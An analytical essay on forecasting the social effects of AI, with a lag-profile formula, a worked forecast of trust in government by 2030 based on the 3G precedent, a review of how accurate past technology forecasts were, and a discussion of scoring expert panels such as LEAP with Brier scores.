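People tend to rush the third step and use whichever past case comes to mind first. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a more disciplined method proposed by the forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong. An administrator defines the new situation and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible, without judging how similar they are. The experts then rate how similar each case is and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. The administrator applies a rule chosen in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the most similar case. A forecaster working alone can copy the most useful part by writing down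 the cases and the rule before looking up any lags.

### The formula

Each year's new adopters have had a different length of time to respond, so the effect at a given date is a sum over all the years in which people adopted:

*E(T)* = *E*\* × Σₛ *a(s)* × *F(T − s)*

- *E(T)* is the effect in year *T*.
- *E*\* is the long-run effect if everyone adopts.
- *a(s)* is the share of people who first adopted in year *s*.
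- *F(k)* is the lag profile, the share of the effect that has appeared *k* years after adoption.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose 20 percent of people adopt a technology in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and nobody adopts it afterwards. None of the effect has appeared one year after adoption, 25 percent has after two years, 50 percent after three, 75 percent after four and all of it after five. By 2027 the earliest adopters have had four years, the next group three and the latest group two:

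0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.30

The effect in 2027 is therefore 30 percent of what full adoption would eventually bring. Since 60 percent of people have adopted the technology by then, this is half of the effect that level of use will eventually have.

Stretching the profile fourfold means that nothing appears for four years and the full effect takes twenty. The table gives the effect as a percentage of *E*\*, assuming steady growth between the stated points.

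| Year | Original profile | Profile stretched fourfold | No effect at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 45 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2030 | 60 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2036 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 2045 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical in 2027, so a precise study that found no effect that year would rule out the original profile but could not distinguish a slow effect from none. Someone who had given each of the three profiles a one-in-three chance would then give the remaining two 50 percent each, and their probability of an effect would fall only from 67 to 50 percent.

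The difficulty lasts well beyond 2027. If full adoption would eventually reduce an outcome by 10 percent, under the slow profile it would be down 0.75 percent in 2030, too little for most surveys to detect. The Danish finding that two years of chatbot use left earnings and hours unchanged is consistent with both right-hand columns.

The formula assumes that one person's response doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. That is wrong for effects that need many adopters, such as Ogburn's traffic jams, and these effects will start later than the formula predicts. The formula also treats people who adopted in 2023 and 2025 as having adopted the same product, which is doubtful for AI.

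A forecaster can partly allow for light use by counting working hours instead of people. Americans used generative AI in about 6 percent of working hours in mid-2026, so even an effect on work with no lag would have been only about 6 percent as large as if AI assisted every hour.

### Trust in government by 2030

Confidence in government is a reasonable outcome to try the procedure on, because its lag of about a year after 3G arrived is among the best dated in the historical record. 3G probably had its effect because people used it to find things out, and they use chatbots for that too.

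The outcome is the share of adults in countries that do not censor the internet who tell Gallup they have confidence in their national government. The forecast is for the end of 2030. To check it, a researcher would compare regions where the use of chatbots for information rose quickly with regions where it rose slowly. An effect counts as detectable if the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero.

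A 39-point rise in 3G coverage lowered confidence by 2.5 points, so full coverage would have lowered it by about 2.5 / 0.39 = 6.4 points. The effect on each actual user in these countries was probably larger, because some people with coverage never went online and the average includes countries that censored the internet. In the simplest lag profile that fits the 3G data, the whole effect appears after one year, so the forecast counts people who start using chatbots for information by 2029.

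Nobody knows how many there will be in 2029. The Census Bureau's figure for June 2025 was 35 percent of Americans, counting everyone in a household that did so. Assuming a range of 30 to 70 percent for 2029, and using American figures for other countries, gives a fall of between 6.4 × 0.30 = 1.9 and 6.4 × 0.70 = 4.5 points.

The main adjustment is for what people could already find out. 3G brought many people online for the first time, whereas most chatbot users could already search the web. If only a quarter of what they learn about their government is new to them, the low end drops and the range becomes about 0.5 to 4.5 points. Most of that width comes from the two quantities that nobody has measured.

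The probabilities in the next table are judgements, and a reasonable person could move most of them by ten percentage points. They include a 30 percent chance that the comparison with 3G fails altogether, which could happen because companies choose what their chatbots say about politics, or because AI changes trust mainly through jobs. In that case there is no reason to expect trust to fall rather than rise.

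| Result by the end of 2030 | If chatbots work like 3G (70%) | If they do not (30%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset: a detectable effect either way | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Sign: confidence lower | 48% | 20% | 40% |
| Sign: confidence higher | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Size: lower by more than 2 points | 19% | 8% | 16% |
| No detectable effect | 40% | 60% | 46% |

Even if chatbots work like 3G, approval could still rise, as it did in the least corrupt countries when 3G arrived. The probability of onset in that column is only 60 percent, despite the short lag, because a study could easily miss an effect of half a point.

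The most likely result is no detectable effect, but its probability in the table is below 50 percent. According to *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool made the same point with three outcomes. If their probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pool would predict the one with 0.4 and also predict that he would be wrong. A forecast of only "no effect" here would omit the 40 percent chance of a fall.

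### What would change the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which observations would change these numbers, and how:

- Far fewer people than expected use chatbots to find information. The expected size shrinks in proportion.
- Confidence was already falling faster in the high-use regions before 2023. The comparison is then unreliable, and a significant estimate would mean little.
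- Researchers assign people at random to get their political news from a chatbot for several months, and trust moves clearly one way. That should change the probabilities for the sign.
- Governments start to control what chatbots say about politics. 3G had no effect on approval where governments censored the internet, so the chance of any effect drops.
- Confidence rises in the least corrupt countries and falls elsewhere, as it did with 3G. The weight on the comparison should go well above 70 percent.
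- Nothing has appeared by the end of 2028. If a third of the effects that would be detectable by 2030 were still invisible then, the probability of an effect would fall from 54 to about 28 percent.

The last observation is evidence only because the expected lag is short. Ten years without a shortage of experienced professionals would not be evidence, so a forecast of such a shortage is better checked by watching the hiring of beginners.

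Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such triggers in advance and tying them to things people can observe. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research, which would require planners to rethink any assumption of slow progress. They also think decision makers have underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show what a decision would change. A minister who reads that confidence has a 40 percent chance of falling learns little about what to do. Two forecasts, one for a country that requires chatbots to show their sources and one for a country that doesn't, would be more useful, though harder to defend.

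### How past forecasts of social effects did

Ogburn tested his own ideas. Godin records that Ogburn was research director for *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 1937 report for the federal government's National Resources Committee. A newspaper account of the report, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists thirteen inventions to watch, including the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, television and the car trailer.

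In the report, Ogburn's group asked whether the cotton picker would send large numbers of surplus workers from the South to northern and western cities, and whether governments would act in time. Millions of Black southerners did move north and west over the next three decades. But the economic historian Gavin Wright has argued that jobs elsewhere drew people off the land in the 1940s, and that machines displaced them only in the 1950s. Ogburn's group was right about the direction of migration and partly right about its cause, but it gave no date, so the timing can't be checked.

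Other passages named sensible things to look out for, but in terms so hedged that they could hardly have been wrong. According to the report, air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities and the growth of factories there within a generation, and television might become widespread and make propaganda easier.

The report did include lags, but they covered the time before an invention was widely used, which is about when most social effects begin. For nineteen inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, an average of 176 years passed between the first idea and a working model or patent. It took another 24 years to reach practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and 12 more to reach important use, or about fifty years from the first serious work.

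In 1946 Ogburn published a book on the social effects of aviation, covering 21 areas of life. Caslon Analytics' *Forecasting* quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell, who was astonished to find that Ogburn predicted slightly fewer births. Ogburn reasoned that because some couples had put off having a child to buy a car, some would do the same to buy an aeroplane. The analogy may have been sound, but few families ever bought an aeroplane. In the formula, *a(s)* stayed near zero, so the forecast would have failed with any lag profile.

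Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) examines what people between 1876 and the Second World War expected the telephone to do. Some forecasts were impressive. In an 1878 letter, when hardly anyone had a telephone, Alexander Graham Bell described a network that would join homes, shops and factories through a central office. Others were less accurate, such as the hope that the telephone would defeat crime, which came from journalists and reformers rather than from police experts or the people building the system. Pool was more troubled that so few people had made serious forecasts of the telephone's social effects, and that historians and social scientists had since written so little about those effects.

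Forecasts about the internet in the 1990s missed in both directions. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. In 1999 Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a billion people online by the end of 2000, about five years too early. Forecasts of social change were bolder. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty online. Twenty years later, governments that censored the internet were largely preventing 3G from lowering their approval ratings.

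Pool expected new communications technology to change what he called unnatural institutions, including the nation-state, large hierarchical bureaucracies and megacities. In 1997 Etheredge was still waiting to see how many of Pool's predictions would come true. Nearly thirty years later, the nation-state and the bureaucracies are still in place and the largest cities have grown. But because the predictions had no dates, a defender could say the changes are just late. The stretched profile in the table has the same problem.

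Few of the forecasts in the larger tallies concern society. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and specific expertise did not help. On that evidence, an AI researcher's opinion about how AI will affect families deserves no special weight.

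Computing has been the easiest field to predict. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found that more than half had not happened by then. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 percent. AI forecasts may therefore be accurate about what the systems can do but wrong about what people will do with them, as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was.

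*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) did the most careful scoring. It collected 761 forecasts from documents such as *Limits to Growth*, all looking at least ten years ahead, and checked 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and one made in 2026 for 2056 would pass if it happened between 2047 and 2065.

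All the methods beat uninformed guessing, and trend analysis beat expert opinion. Events were as likely to come early as late, so there is no general reason to make every forecast date later. Mullins found that no time frame gave more accurate forecasts than another, but the accuracy rule probably helps explain that, since it allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error.

An earlier related study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This suggests that a forecaster could ask an expert panel how likely a social effect is and use a lag profile to estimate when it would occur. But neither study scored forecasts about political or cultural change, so this is an extrapolation.

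### Panels of experts and how to score them

The largest current panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of how people's expectations about AI change. It collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the institute's early findings. The experts expect AI to have substantial effects by 2040 in areas including work, science and companionship. Their median forecast is that AI will rank as a "technology of the century".

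Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Using only the median leaves out both. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War, sends experts a summary of one another's anonymous answers and lets them revise, in the hope that they will converge. The National Research Council notes that a push for consensus can suppress useful information. The disagreement LEAP publishes is a better guide than a consensus to how wide a forecast's range should be.

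The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. If it happens, the median expert will score 0.16, those who said 81 percent will score 0.04, and those who said 30 percent will score 0.49. If it does not, their scores will be 0.36, 0.66 and 0.09 respectively.

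One question can't show whether the panel is well calibrated, and this one is about technical progress. The questions about society are harder to score. No statistic will show in 2040 whether AI was the technology of the century, so somebody will have to judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes asking the panel about AI's impact by 2040 again, about a year after first asking. Repeating a question is useful well before 2040 because it shows how people revise their views, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are accurate.

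The institute has tried to get round the problem by asking panellists to predict how other panellists will answer, but this led to a mistake. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal pointed out that such a prediction is not the probability of the outcome itself. A panellist who is certain that AI progress will be slow, but expects 20 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20 percent despite thinking rapid progress has no chance. The institute revised its report. Questions about other people's views are still useful because they can make respondents more willing to be honest, but readers have to know which kind of question was asked.

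Some newer questions have clearer answers, so it will be possible to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes questions about losses from cybercrime and the chance that some of the ten largest economies will become less democratic. But these outcomes are national totals without a comparison group, so even a perfect forecast would not show how much AI had contributed.

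Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on precise questions about next year can be poorly calibrated on vague ones about the 2040s. They rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least robust signals available. They also point out that a forecast can become a plan. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, and the industry then used it as a schedule. A forecast that comes true because people planned around it scores well without having been a good prediction.

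The forecast about trust in government has three possible results, so its score is the sum of three squared errors. If no change is detectable by the end of 2030, the score is 0.54² + 0.40² + 0.14² = 0.47. A detectable fall would score 0.59, and a detectable rise would score 1.11. Giving each result a one-in-three chance would score 0.67 whatever happened, so the forecast gets a lower, better score than that guess unless trust rises.

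A single score is mostly luck, and a forecaster needs perhaps a few dozen, on outcomes with different lags, before the average is a useful measure of skill. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that those with poor records rarely reviewed their past errors seriously. They tended to pick out a few predictions that had sounded right and use them to promote new ones. A forecaster can avoid this with little effort by writing down the outcome being forecast, the date, the probabilities and the reasons before anyone can know the answer, and by keeping the failed forecasts on record.
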